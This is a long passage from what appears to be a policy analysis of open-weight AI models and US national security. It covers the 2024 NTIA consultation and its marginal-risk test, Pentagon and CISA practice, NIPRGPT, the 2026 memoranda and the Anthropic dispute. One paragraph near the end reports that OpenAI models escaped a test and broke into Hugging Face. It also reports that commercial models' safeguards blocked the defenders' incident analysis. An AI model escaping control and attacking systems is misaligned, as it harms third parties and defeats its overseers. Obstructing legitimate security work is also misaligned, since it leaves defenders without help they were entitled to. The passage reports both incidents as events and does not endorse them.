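Gladstone also had an interest of its own, since it made its living by briefing officials on AI and its plan recommended that the government spend heavily on educating them about it. Beall, the third author, had left by the time the plan came out and launched a political fundraising group for AI safety that same day. Neither fact makes the plan's analysis wrong. Two people affiliated with CNAS reached opposite conclusions within two months of each other, which suggests that their assumptions mattered more than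 CNAS's donors.

### Where the debate stood by 2026

McBride's view gained ground first. Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2025) introduced a Lawfare discussion that August by describing the turn toward open source as "swift" after early fears that its risks outweighed its benefits. McBride took part in the discussion, and by then was also advising on technology and geopolitics at the Tony Blair Institute.

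The prediction that China would become a leading supplier of open models held up well. Withers had expected the best open models to fall further behind closed ones, because training costs were rising toward a billion dollars and companies were sharing less about their methods. Mistral had already kept its strongest model closed. Withers did not foresee how much Chinese companies would spend on models they then gave away. In February 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu released an open-weight model that scored just behind the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models on popular coding tests.

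McBride's warning about restrictions remains untested because the United States never restricted open weights. Chinese models spread anyway, so openness was not enough to keep the American lead, but nobody can say whether a ban would have ended it sooner.

CNAS turned its attention to the Chinese models themselves. Daniel Remler joined from the State Department, where he had led AI policy in an office for emerging technology. In CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), he argued that Washington should judge Chinese models by what they can do, not only by how far they trail American ones. A Chinese model that can run a cyberattack on its own is still dangerous if an American model is better. Remler thought that relative rankings, such as Withers's ceiling, make officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. He also claimed that dependence on Chinese models gives Beijing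 leverage, citing among other sources a 2025 CSET study by Kyle Miller and colleagues on how researchers use open models.

Remler still opposed a quick ban. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published by Just Security in August 2026, he wanted the government to test Chinese models and publish the results, then set standards for trustworthy models, and only then restrict the ones that fail. A ban would come too late for copies already downloaded, and without published evidence it would look arbitrary to allies. Edouard Harris had argued for a ban because a release cannot be undone. The difference is that Washington can stop an American company before it releases a model, but by the time it acts against a Chinese model, the weights are already out.

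Remler also saw less protection in openness than McBride had. An American company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines keeps its data in-house but still gets whatever political slant and security flaws the developers left in the model, and Remler worried that code a startup wrote with such a model could end up with a defense contractor. Remler went further and wanted to slow the Chinese developers directly, with tighter chip controls and sanctions on companies that copy American models.

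In April 2026, CNAS still saw a role for open-weight models. It wrote that many foreign governments see open weights as the most practical way to avoid dependence on one vendor, and it advised American companies on how to win these governments as customers (CNAS 2026). In September, CNAS's *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026), a commentary first published in The Free Press, treated free Chinese models as a threat to the roughly $700 billion that American companies were spending on AI infrastructure that year.

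CNAS scheduled an online debate on open weights for September 3, 2026, between Remler, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations and Ian Reynolds, who works on public policy for Hugging Face. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a newsletter published the day before, described the subject as how the United States should treat Chinese open models, whereas two years earlier NTIA had asked Withers about American ones.

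By then, Chinese officials were facing a question similar to the one Withers had put to Washington. According to a CNAS commentary (2026), Reuters reported in July 2026 that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. One option was to ban publishing those models entirely.

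## What did the NTIA consultation hear, and why did it advise against restrictions?

Withers's letter was one of 332 comments that NTIA received in 2024. In its July 30 report, the agency advised the president to monitor open weights but not to restrict them for the time being. It thought there was too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. NTIA had chosen marginal risk as its measure before the comment period closed, which made a ban harder to argue for, but this was not its only reason for advising against one.

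### The request for comment

NTIA published its request in late February and accepted replies until March 27. The Federal Register notice had nine groups of questions, mostly about competition, research, civil rights, licensing and the meaning of "open". Two questions dealt directly with national security. NTIA asked whether states or other groups could use open weights in new ways to threaten infrastructure, public health, defense or the economy. It also asked how the spread of open models could support American security interests, the question that Withers took up.

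NTIA asked several other questions that mattered to security officials, including how long open models take to match closed ones, whether anyone can regain control of weights that have already spread, and whether some people or organizations should not have access at all. The question closest to the Pentagon's interests as a customer was whether the government should follow different standards from private industry when it hires companies that use open models.

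The NTIA instructed commenters who described a security threat to compare it with the threat from closed models and from other software and sources of information, so those who followed the instructions were already estimating marginal risk.

### The event at CSIS

On March 21, six days before the deadline, CSIS held a public discussion of the request, opened by Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA. Davidson (2024), in *National Security and Open Weight Models*, said NTIA had already learned how important it was to focus on marginal risks and benefits. He asked for views on how foreign adversaries might use open models, and how that danger compared with the danger from closed models.

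Gregory Allen of CSIS, who chaired the panel, said in a discussion of chip controls that publishing weights might "give in software what we are preventing China from doing with the hardware" (CSIS transcript, *Surveying the Future of U.S. Open Foundation Model Policy*, 2024). He called this an open question, and nobody on the panel tried to answer it.

Steve Kelly had been a senior director on the National Security Council staff until the previous July, and now worked for the Institute for Security and Technology. Kelly said that "dual use" is an export control term for goods with both civilian and military uses, and that a model capable of so many tasks could help a foreign army or intelligence service. Kelly also worried that authoritarian governments would use such models to watch dissidents and minorities. But almost every danger had a corresponding benefit, Kelly said, since a model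 that helps hackers can also help the people defending a network. When Allen asked whether any safeguards would deal with the risks, Kelly said the institute was still studying the question and had no view yet.

The State Department's panelist was Steve Lang, a deputy assistant secretary in its cyberspace bureau. He had just returned from G-7 meetings in Italy, where open weights had not come up as a separate topic. Another panelist, Aviya Skowron, had noticed that at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023 the delegations praised open source in their speeches, except the American and British ones. Lang was not sure this was right, but said American officials are often cautious on the subject because of how others might interpret their words on technology transfer.

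Skowron was head of policy at EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory that publishes open models, and thought the weights were usually the wrong place to intervene. To prevent a biological attack, for example, Skowron would require companies that make DNA to order to refuse dangerous sequences, because stopping a model from ever suggesting one is much harder. Skowron also feared that if America restricted open models, a student who could not afford a closed model would turn to a foreign one with terms that Americans dislike.

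Travis Hall, who was overseeing the report for NTIA, said the agency had heard that the United States would find it "difficult if not impossible to go it alone" with any restrictions. Allen asked what would count as good evidence about harms that had not happened yet. Hall wanted commenters to propose remedies for such harms that would not destroy innovation, and to say which model abilities should trigger action. This was a demanding request because, as Hall acknowledged, technical experts disagreed even about what current models could do.

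Hall also suggested that the White House had given NTIA the job because the agency writes policy advice and almost never regulates, and because its mission is a thriving digital economy, which includes researchers and hobbyists as well as companies. Hall said that NTIA was considering national security too. Still, its mission made it likely to consider the benefits of openness fully.

### Who answered

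NTIA cited dozens of comments in its endnotes. The table below lists the security bodies that submitted some of them. It also includes OpenAI, whose comment dealt with state-backed hackers, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a university group that works on epidemics and biological weapons.

| Commenter | What NTIA cited it for |
| --- | --- |
| CISA | Developers can build in protections, and responsibly made open models are probably less prone to harm than models the public cannot audit |
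| RAND | Outsiders can find flaws in open models, but access through an API offers many of the same benefits with less risk, and any controls need foreign partners |
| CSET | Most AI tools for designing biological molecules come from academic laboratories that could not easily run an API |
| CNAS | Chinese laboratories had reused the design of Meta's Llama |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Users can add dangerous biological abilities after release, so the government should prepare export controls but not impose them yet |
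| OpenAI | It could detect and disrupt state-backed hackers because it had kept its models closed |

CISA was the only federal security agency among them. Its response is dated May 2024, after the public deadline, and the passages NTIA quoted are favorable to openness. They deal mainly with harms that the people running a model do not want, such as a security flaw in a model at a power company, rather than with a foreign army's deliberate use of a model. RAND's comment, as quoted, was milder than Matheny's testimony to senators a year earlier.

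The endnotes cite no comment from the Defense Department, an intelligence agency or a large defense contractor, though any of them may still have filed one, because NTIA quoted only some of the 332 comments. Microsoft and Google, which sell cloud computing to the Pentagon, did comment, but NTIA quoted them on degrees of openness and general risk, not on military work. The public comments are on Regulations.gov under docket NTIA-2023-0009.

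Hall said at the CSIS event that other agencies review reports like this one, so they would probably agree with whatever NTIA advised. Defense officials could therefore also have raised any objections to a draft during that review, out of public view.

### One model put to the test

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- Open dual-use foundation models pose more of the risk than closed ones do.
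- Dual-use foundation models pose more of it than other technology, such as search engines, and more than AI models too small to meet the definition. (NTIA put the line at 10 billion weights.)
- Future open models would pose more of it than the open models already published.

The last condition mattered mainly for proposals to restrict weights, since no rule can recall a model that has already been released. NTIA did not apply the test to a particular model, but Meta had released a good candidate, Llama 3.1 405B, on July 23, a week before the report. The model has 405 billion weights and, by Meta's account, could compete with the best closed models of the time. Meta used a little under 4 × 10²⁵ calculations to train it, well below the executive order's threshold of 10²⁶ for reporting to the government.

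Llama 3.1 405B had similar abilities to closed models but differed in who could supervise its use. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt hackers from several states who were using its models, and that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the weights on their own machines. Meta had no such power over a downloaded copy of Llama. The condition is therefore easily met for deliberate misuse, most clearly when a foreign military wants privacy. NTIA pointed out, however, that the hackers had chosen closed models when open ones were available.

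The comparison with search engines and small models is more mixed. NTIA found that no model at the time, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical or biological weapons than the internet did. Meta reported much the same after a trial in which volunteers planned an attack, some with Llama and others with only the internet. Phishing emails don't meet the condition either, since a small model can write them. Military staff work, such as sorting through intelligence reports, probably does meet it, because a larger model is noticeably better at it. But small models were catching up. NTIA noted that Llama 3 with 8 billion weights beat the earlier Llama 2 with 70 billion on a number of tests.

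Llama 3.1 405B also surpassed earlier open models. One of the largest, Falcon 180B from the United Arab Emirates, had only recently overtaken GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022.

| Risk from Llama 3.1 405B | More than closed models? | More than search engines and small models? | More than earlier open models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use by a foreign military or AI industry | Yes | Probably | Yes |
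| Help for a non-expert making a chemical or biological weapon | Probably | No | Unclear |
| Phishing and simple malware | Yes | Mostly no | Slightly |
| Sophisticated cyberattacks | Yes | Unclear | Probably |

So the risk most likely to meet all three conditions was the one Allen and Withers worried about, that American weights would help a rival state. NTIA had very little ability to measure that risk.

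The result also depends on the date. On July 22, Llama 3.1 405B would have counted as an addition to the risk from earlier open models. By the time NTIA's report came out, it was already published, and the next release would have to be more dangerous than Llama to count. A series of releases could make open models much more dangerous without any single one adding much risk. NTIA recognized part of this problem, warning that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one. But its test compares each release only with earlier ones, so it does not measure the cumulative increase.

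### What NTIA found

NTIA judged that many American open models were better than most closed models made elsewhere. It said that "countries of concern", its term for rival states such as China, could use open models to save the cost of training and spend the money on products, talent or other technology. Their engineers could also learn from an open model's design. NTIA listed military uses that included recognizing targets, simulating combat, jamming signals and coordinating swarms of drones, and suggested that a rival might develop one specialized model for weapons and another for disinformation.

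The evidence behind this was weak. NTIA's source for the list of military uses was a 2021 article about AI in armed forces generally, written before ChatGPT existed. Its sources for China's dependence on American models were a *New York Times* report and Withers's comment. NTIA was also unsure how a rival's gains from open weights compared with the gains from the rival's own research.

NTIA described the benefits just as tentatively. If American open models were good and free, other countries might use them instead of building their own or adopting China's, and that would help the United States set standards. NTIA named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as partners that supported open models. It also conceded that applications built on American weights would not necessarily preserve democratic values.

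On chemical and biological weapons, NTIA relied heavily on the RAND experiment that had found no significant benefit to teams planning an attack. It added that information might not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. It was more concerned about biological design tools, models trained on data such as DNA sequences. These might produce something new, whereas a chatbot mostly repeats what people have already written. One such tool, Evo, has only 7 billion weights, below NTIA's threshold. Its developers had not intended it to have dangerous abilities, but the Johns Hopkins center reported that within a month of its release someone had fine-tuned it on data about viruses that infect humans. The center added that no published study had tested models deliberately trained for such work, so the reassuring results were little evidence about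 them.

NTIA was less sure about cyberattacks. Like Withers, it thought experienced attackers could fine-tune an open model on their own data. It cited a report that criminals had used Llama 2 to write tools for stealing employees' passwords. But hackers already had free attack software such as Metasploit and might not bother to learn a new method. In the near term, NTIA expected the biggest effect to be on phishing and similar tricks. Open models also helped defenders, because a company can run one in-house on sensitive data and use it to imitate an attacker. NTIA did not say whether attackers or defenders gained more.

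### Why NTIA chose monitoring

NTIA considered three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting them.

Restrictions could have included a ban, export controls, or a staged release in which developers first give the model to a small group. They might have kept biological models away from attackers and slowed rival states. But NTIA thought they would also hinder safety research and push investment abroad, and that the risks would persist if other countries kept publishing strong models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights, as some courts have found for software code. NTIA left that question open.

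Promoting open-weight models through subsidies or government purchases would have burdened companies least. NTIA rejected this option because it thought officials would learn little about the risks and might make them worse.

Monitoring would be expensive and might force companies to reveal trade secrets, and NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks. NTIA still favored monitoring, mainly because it would give the government time to hire experts and gather evidence. A ban would have reduced that evidence, because researchers learn a great deal by examining open models. NTIA proposed to work in three stages.

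**Collect.** The government would test the best closed models, because their abilities tend to appear in open models months or years later. NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway", the time officials have to prepare. Commenters disagreed about its length. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about a year and a half, the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year, and Meta thought no general estimate was possible. If Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4, as Meta's comparisons suggested, the runway in that case was 16 months.

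**Evaluate.** Officials would choose warning signs for each danger and set thresholds in advance. An appendix illustrates this with a grid for homemade weapons. One axis is how much training a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to none. The other is where that person could get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. If someone with a master's degree could make the weapon using materials from a specialist supplier that faced no legal restrictions, officials would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If it took a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, they would do nothing. NTIA left the real thresholds to specialists.

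**Act.** The government could then require licenses, limit a model to hosted access or order sites such as Hugging Face not to carry it. It could instead leave the weights unrestricted and control laboratory materials. NTIA mentioned export law as one possible source of authority but did not examine whether it would work.

NTIA acknowledged that, under its plan, evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after someone had released a dangerous model, when restrictions would be too late. Its answer was to test closed models first. That works if open models trail closed ones by long enough for officials to run tests, reach a decision and enforce it, and if the open model's developer is subject to American law. Neither condition held in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed o1.

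### Where the burden of proof fell

NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to reject them forever. This uncertainty favored developers, who could keep publishing while the question stayed open. NTIA also wanted a lot of evidence before the government changed course, and marginal risks would have to "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits. In principle the three conditions applied to benefits as well, but NTIA had no figures showing that open weights won allies or spread American standards. Nobody had to supply them, because nobody needed permission to publish.

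NTIA put the burden of proof on the advocates of restriction mainly because it treated open publication as the norm. The marginal-risk test alone does not explain this, because it measures danger without settling what to do when the measurement is uncertain. NTIA could have kept the test and required developers to show that a strong model added little risk before they published it. Bengio had asked senators for something close to that in 2023, and there is a good argument for it, since a release, unlike a restriction, cannot be reversed.

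The report's scope also weakened the case for restrictions. The clearest harm NTIA found from open models was sexual images of children, and of adults who had not consented. People made these images with models that had far fewer than 10 billion weights. Those models were too small to fall within the report's scope, so a restriction on dual-use models would not have applied to them.

NTIA might have given similar advice in July 2024 even with the opposite default. None of the security bodies called for an immediate ban in the passages NTIA quoted. The Johns Hopkins center thought the biological risks were grave, but it wanted the government only to have export controls ready. A domestic ban would also have left Mistral and the developers of Falcon free to publish their models.

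NTIA's reasoning is weakest on the use of open models by foreign militaries. It advised waiting for evidence, but that evidence is hard to get when a model's maker cannot see who uses the downloaded copies. Intelligence agencies might have known more, but a public consultation was a poor way to find out. The lack of proof in 2024 is weaker evidence about this risk than about biological weapons, where researchers could run experiments.

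### What became of the monitoring plan

NTIA did not name an agency to lead the monitoring or set deadlines, so much depended on whether other officials took it up.

The testing of closed models went ahead. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and it later tested Chinese open-weight models too.

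Other parts lapsed. NTIA had counted on the executive order's requirement that developers report their safety test results to the government, but President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. It is unclear whether any agency ever drew up the thresholds.

NTIA had also wanted the government to decide which models needed testing before developers published their weights, and to make the results public where possible. The White House's voluntary tests of August 2026 did not meet this goal because they left out open-weight models.

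## What did defense and security agencies themselves want from open weights?

NTIA quoted no comment from the Defense Department, so the best evidence of what the military wanted is what it built and bought. Its officials asked for models they could run on their own networks, replace quickly and use without a supplier's conditions. Open weights suit all these demands, yet neither the department's 2024 summary of its work on generative AI nor its 2026 AI strategy mentions them, and as of the end of August 2026 its main AI portal offered only closed models. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, was much more willing to praise open models publicly.

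### Task Force Lima

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima in the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) in August 2023, five months after the LLaMA leak, to find uses for generative AI. That November, she told a press briefing that the department was "mindful of the potential risks and benefits" of large language models, DefenseScoop reported.

The task force finished in December 2024. According to the CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), units across the military were trying out language models and running short of computing power. Purchasing rules written for hardware and procedures for approving software were slowing them down. The CDAO wanted the Defense Department to make sure it could license frontier models (the most capable available) for its own networks. It also wanted the department to rely on commercial products and save its own research for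 cases they did not cover. It wanted to expand two chatbots built by the services, the Air Force's NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT, so that staff would stop typing sensitive material into public ones.

The summary left out open weights, though it was published five months after NTIA's report and weeks after Meta opened Llama to the US military. The omission reflected the office's focus on getting working tools to people at their desks, most of which it expected to buy, rather than hostility to open weights. The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which took over from the task force, set out to deploy "cutting-edge AI-enabled tools, to include frontier models", according to the CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*.

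Craig Martell, who ran the CDAO until April 2024, had strong views about suppliers but shared little of them with Congress. In his *Statement for the Record* (2024), submitted five days before NTIA's deadline for comments, the paragraph on Task Force Lima described a way of judging whether a language model is ready for a given job, but did not mention who holds the weights. He was blunter with an audience of vendors that spring. He said companies could still make money from the Pentagon, but no longer by trapping it, because "locking us up doesn't work", and that in future they should let the department see the whole algorithm they were selling it (AFCEA's *Clean Data First, Develop AI Later*). Open weights give a customer much of that access and an API gives nothing like it, but Martell did not draw that conclusion. His office's answer to lock-in was Open DAGIR, which the CDAO described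 as a "multi-vendor ecosystem" built around government-owned repositories, and in which "open" refers to the way the parts connect.

### CISA's case for openness

In 2024, the month after CISA sent NTIA its comments, two of its open-source software specialists, Cable and Black, published the agency's position on its website. In *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons*, they wrote that CISA saw "significant value" in open models for cybersecurity, competition and innovation. They based this partly on the history of hacking tools. Security specialists had debated for decades whether to publish tools that both attackers and defenders can use, and most had concluded that publication helps defenders more, since attackers often get the tools anyway.

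This is the marginal-risk argument, applied to an older technology. It works well for phishing or for finding common software flaws. It works less well for biological weapons, where defenders can't simply download the same tool and fix the vulnerability. Cable and Black also conceded that nobody could foresee every use of AI.

Cable and Black also sorted the harms from AI by the intent of the person running the model. Someone who wants to break into a network will get around most protections a developer adds, so they recommended other measures, such as filtering the training data or writing software without the usual weaknesses. A power company that runs a model wants it to be safe and will keep the protections in place. Cable and Black thought public debate had focused on malicious users and neglected cases like the power company's, where openness could do the most good because outsiders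 could check a model for flaws and hidden backdoors.

That benefit is smaller when a developer does not disclose the training data, they wrote, because users then have only a limited ability to understand a model's vulnerabilities or fix them. Two years later CISA turned this reservation into advice for federal agencies. Its July 2026 guide, as described in Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026), recommends that an agency find out how an "open source" model was trained before using it and, if it can't, treat the model as proprietary software of uncertain origin and manage the risk more strictly. Llama and most other well-known open-weight models would fall into that category, since their makers keep the training data private. The same guide encourages agencies to use ordinary open-source software, partly because it makes them less dependent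 on one supplier.

CISA never claimed to have settled the question of misuse. Among other questions, it asked its outside advisers how it could protect the public and private sectors from misuse of models with widely available weights, and they published their answers in October 2024 (CISA 2024). Biden's order required the leaders of CISA's parent department, Homeland Security, to study dangerous models, but it is unclear whether they had a position of their own.

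### NIPRGPT

The Air Force had meanwhile given hundreds of thousands of people access to publicly available models. On June 10, 2024, the Air Force Research Laboratory launched NIPRGPT, a chatbot named after the military's unclassified network, the NIPRNet. Staff used it to summarize documents, draft memos and write code.

The laboratory built NIPRGPT from publicly available models and had not committed to any vendor, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force, Space Force unveil tool for AI experimentation*. The system therefore almost certainly used open weights, at least at first. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) does not name the models and classes the system's architecture as controlled information that staff may not share publicly. It does state that NIPRGPT "has never loaded nor accessed nation state actor LLMs", which presumably excludes Chinese ones.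 By late 2025 an Air Force spokesperson described the system as a set of commercial tools that industry had integrated, so the mix of models may have changed.

The laboratory meant NIPRGPT to be temporary. At the launch its chief information officer, Alexis Bonnell, called it a "critical bridge" for use while larger commercial tools went through security checks (Air Force Research Laboratory). Five months later Amanda Bullock, the laboratory's AI lead, hoped commercial products would "vastly surpass" it. When users asked for their own copy of NIPRGPT, her team would point them to a small company that already sold what they needed. Bullock also said the laboratory lacked computing power, both in its own machines and at its commercial suppliers (DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force's experimental NIPRGPT chatbot*).

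About 80,000 people used NIPRGPT in its first three months and 700,000 by the end, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. The users included soldiers as well as Air Force personnel, and on April 17, 2025, the Army blocked NIPRGPT on its networks. Gabriel Chiulli, the Army technology official who made the decision, had learned from a survey that soldiers were putting real Army data into the experimental tool. He worried about conflicting rules for that data and about keeping records that the public could request. He also expected that someone would eventually have to pay for NIPRGPT, which was free to its users, or shut it down (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Army Blocks Air Force’s AI Program Over Data Security Concerns*).

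The Air Force shut NIPRGPT down on December 31, 2025, when the contract ended. It had planned to do this during 2026, but on December 9 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal for all of its roughly three million staff, starting with Google's Gemini. NIPRGPT's users got three weeks' notice and no tool for exporting their work, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. Neither the Army nor the Air Force cited the models' openness as a reason for dropping the system. Its history suggests that publicly available models were useful to the Air Force mainly because it could use them before closed models had security approval.

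The Army did not follow the Air Force's example. In January 2026 it was keeping both CamoGPT and a commercial workspace that gives soldiers a choice of models, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

### Getting a model onto an isolated network

NIPRGPT ran on an unclassified network, where a connection to an outside provider is at least conceivable. On a secret network the model has to come inside. With an open-weight model, the work goes roughly like this:

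1. Staff choose a model and check its origin. For NIPRGPT, the Air Force applied federal purchasing rules as well as its own security requirements.
2. On a machine with internet access, they download the weights and the software that runs them. They confirm that the files match the ones the developer published and scan them for malicious code.
3. They carry the files into the isolated network, on approved storage media or over a link that sends data in one direction only.
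4. They install everything on servers inside, which need enough graphics memory to hold the weights.
5. They connect the model to the unit's documents. Usually they do not retrain it. A search program finds the passages relevant to each question and hands them to the model along with it, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The system also has to keep users away from documents they have no right to see, and record what everyone does.
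6. Testers attack the system. If a senior official accepts the risks that remain, that official signs an authorization to operate, which any software needs before it can run on a government network.
7. For each new version of the model, staff go through most of this again.

Open weights make it easier for a unit to obtain a model and fine-tune it. A unit can download Llama the same day without asking Meta, whereas the maker of a closed model must agree to put a copy in a secure data center and can attach terms. Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor, spent about a year adapting Llama 3 for tasks such as combat planning, and by November 2024 officials were using the result in several classified environments (DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024)).

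The remaining steps take as much work for an open model as for a closed one, and authorization can be the slowest. One commander can refuse to recognize another's approval, so the Army could block a system that the Air Force had cleared. Computing power is also a constraint no matter who made the model, as Task Force Lima and Bullock both complained.

Some closed models are also available in secure government environments. OpenAI's ChatGPT Gov lets agencies host the product in Microsoft's government cloud, GovCIO Media & Research reported, and Anthropic adapted a version of Claude for classified networks. Open weights have a clearer advantage away from data centers. Nick Chaillan, whose company Ask Sage runs the Army's commercial workspace, said he had designed it to run on anything "from a backpack to a cloud". A model running on a device with no network connection needs its weights stored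 on that device, and the large closed-model companies do not usually give customers their weights.

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 seemed to offer the military a leading American company's model that it could keep its own copy of. Suppliers such as the translation company Lilt had an obvious use for it. But the Pentagon's largest purchases were of closed models. Six months after the release, OpenAI agreed to put its closed models on the classified network, and the OpenAI product that reached GenAI.mil was ChatGPT.

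### The 2026 memoranda

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy on January 9, 2026 that committed the Department of War (2026) to replacing parts of its AI systems "at commercial velocity". Program managers must require standard, documented interfaces so that another company can install a new component without the main contractor's help. Hegseth also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, free from usage policies that might limit lawful military work. He gave officials 180 days to start writing "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services.

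President Trump went further on June 5 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and told defense and intelligence agencies to adapt "commercial or open-source" AI from a wide range of suppliers. He also ordered them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary could disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system the military relies on. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, but can grant exceptions for up to a year.

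Open-weight and closed models can both satisfy these orders, but in different ways:

| Demand | Open-weight model | Closed model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newest model within 30 days | Possible, but the newest open model may be weaker than the best closed one | Possible if the vendor cooperates |
| Easy replacement | Yes, if the interfaces are standard | The same |
| Any lawful use | The licence may set limits, but the developer has no technical way to enforce them | Depends on the contract and on what the model refuses to do |
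| No outsider can disable or alter it | True of any copy on a government server | Needs contract terms, or a copy that the vendor cannot reach |

The last row gives the best official argument for open weights in either memorandum, although Trump did not make it explicitly. He asked agencies to set up exchanges for sharing models across separate networks, which is easier if they hold the files and can copy them freely. His memorandum encourages the use of open models, but it also tells agencies to help American companies protect their most advanced closed models from distillation.

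Trump's order also has an odd gap. It is aimed at companies and adversaries, but a week later a licensing demand from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to turn off two models for every customer.

Hegseth's 30-day target favors closed models as long as they are the strongest, and the Pentagon has taken it seriously. An official said the department had recently installed a version of Gemini four days after Google released it. On August 31, 2026, GenAI.mil added ChatGPT, from OpenAI, and Grok, from Elon Musk's companies. All three had clearance for sensitive but unclassified data, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. An official told Vincent that the department was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". All three models were closed, however, so staff could switch if one vendor withdrew but would still depend on a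 company for whichever model they used.

### The break with Anthropic

Claude was supposed to be on that list. Anthropic had adapted it for classified work, and the military used it in its Maven platform. According to Pentagon officials in *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (New York Times, in The Philadelphia Inquirer), the dispute began when Anthropic presented 25 pages of restrictions on how the military could use the model. After months of argument, two restrictions remained. At a meeting in February 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked Hegseth for assurances that the military would not use Claude to surveil Americans at home or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Hegseth answered that Raytheon does not tell the military how to use its missiles, and that such decisions belong to the government.

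When Amodei held firm, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered its staff to remove the company's products. Anthropic sued, and in late August a federal district judge ruled that the designation and the measures that followed were "illegal and baseless".

Supporters of open weights point to the dispute as proof that an army should not depend on a model whose maker can set conditions. The argument has some merit, because Anthropic could bargain only by holding the weights and writing the terms. The developer of a model already on the Pentagon's servers would have had little to bargain with. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said in May that the department had made a mistake by relying too heavily on one producer.

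But the disruption came from the order to remove Claude. By the Pentagon's own account, Anthropic did not switch anything off. In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by September 1 or put their Pentagon business at risk, and within a month it told them to stand by instead. An order to remove an open-weight model would be just as disruptive, since contractors would still have to search their software for it. It might be harder to carry out, because nobody has a customer list for a model that can be downloaded for free.

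The military was also able to replace Claude. By August, officials said, nearly all the military systems that had used it had moved to other frontier models, and Maven no longer used any Anthropic tools. Lockheed Martin expected little effect on its business because it did not rely on any single language model. This supports Michael's case for having several suppliers. Open models can add to the number of suppliers, but the Pentagon replaced Claude with closed ones.

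Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding and exploiting software flaws, was harder to give up. The company announced it about two months after the break, and the NSA got permission to keep testing it despite the ban, to check American military networks and look for weaknesses in foreign ones. One former official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament". An open-weight model would have made the exception unnecessary only if it had been as good as Mythos at the same work.

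Companies' control over their models caused a practical problem that July, though not for the Pentagon. OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security team tried to investigate with commercial American models, but the models' safety systems blocked the attackers' commands and code, which the team had to submit for analysis. The team then installed GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

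Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, took this as a warning for the military. Ondrejka is the chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands, and acknowledged a commercial interest in easier access. The essay proposes giving verified defenders access to the strongest American models rather than publishing more weights. It concedes that the safeguards exist for a good reason, since the skills used to reconstruct an attack can also be used to build one. Hugging Face was free to fall back on a Chinese model, but a military team in the same position probably would not have been, because the Air Force had kept models of that kind off NIPRGPT.

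## Where did defense contractors and their AI suppliers stand?

Suppliers' positions on open weights depended largely on what they sold. Companies that built on others' models, or sold the machines that run them, argued for open release. Large weapons makers used open models but seldom campaigned for them. Sellers of closed models split in July 2026, when OpenAI and Google signed an industry letter supporting open weights and Anthropic did not.

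### Meta's exception for the military

On November 4, 2024, Meta announced that US defense and security agencies, and the companies that supply them, could use Llama. Llama's use policy had ruled out military work, warfare and the nuclear industry. Meta kept that rule but made an exception for the United States and, according to the Deccan Herald, for Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Assaad noted in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (2024) that the decision seemed to contradict Meta's list of prohibited uses.

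Meta's ban on military use of Llama had mostly held back Americans. Contractors with federal business to protect could hardly ignore the licence, while researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama without permission, as Reuters reported three days before Meta announced an exception for US national security work. Meta also seems to have approved some contractors' work privately before then, since Scale AI and Lockheed Martin both described working tools on the day of the announcement.

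Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, named fourteen partners in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* but described a specific job for only half of them.

| Partner | What Meta said it was doing with Llama |
| --- | --- |
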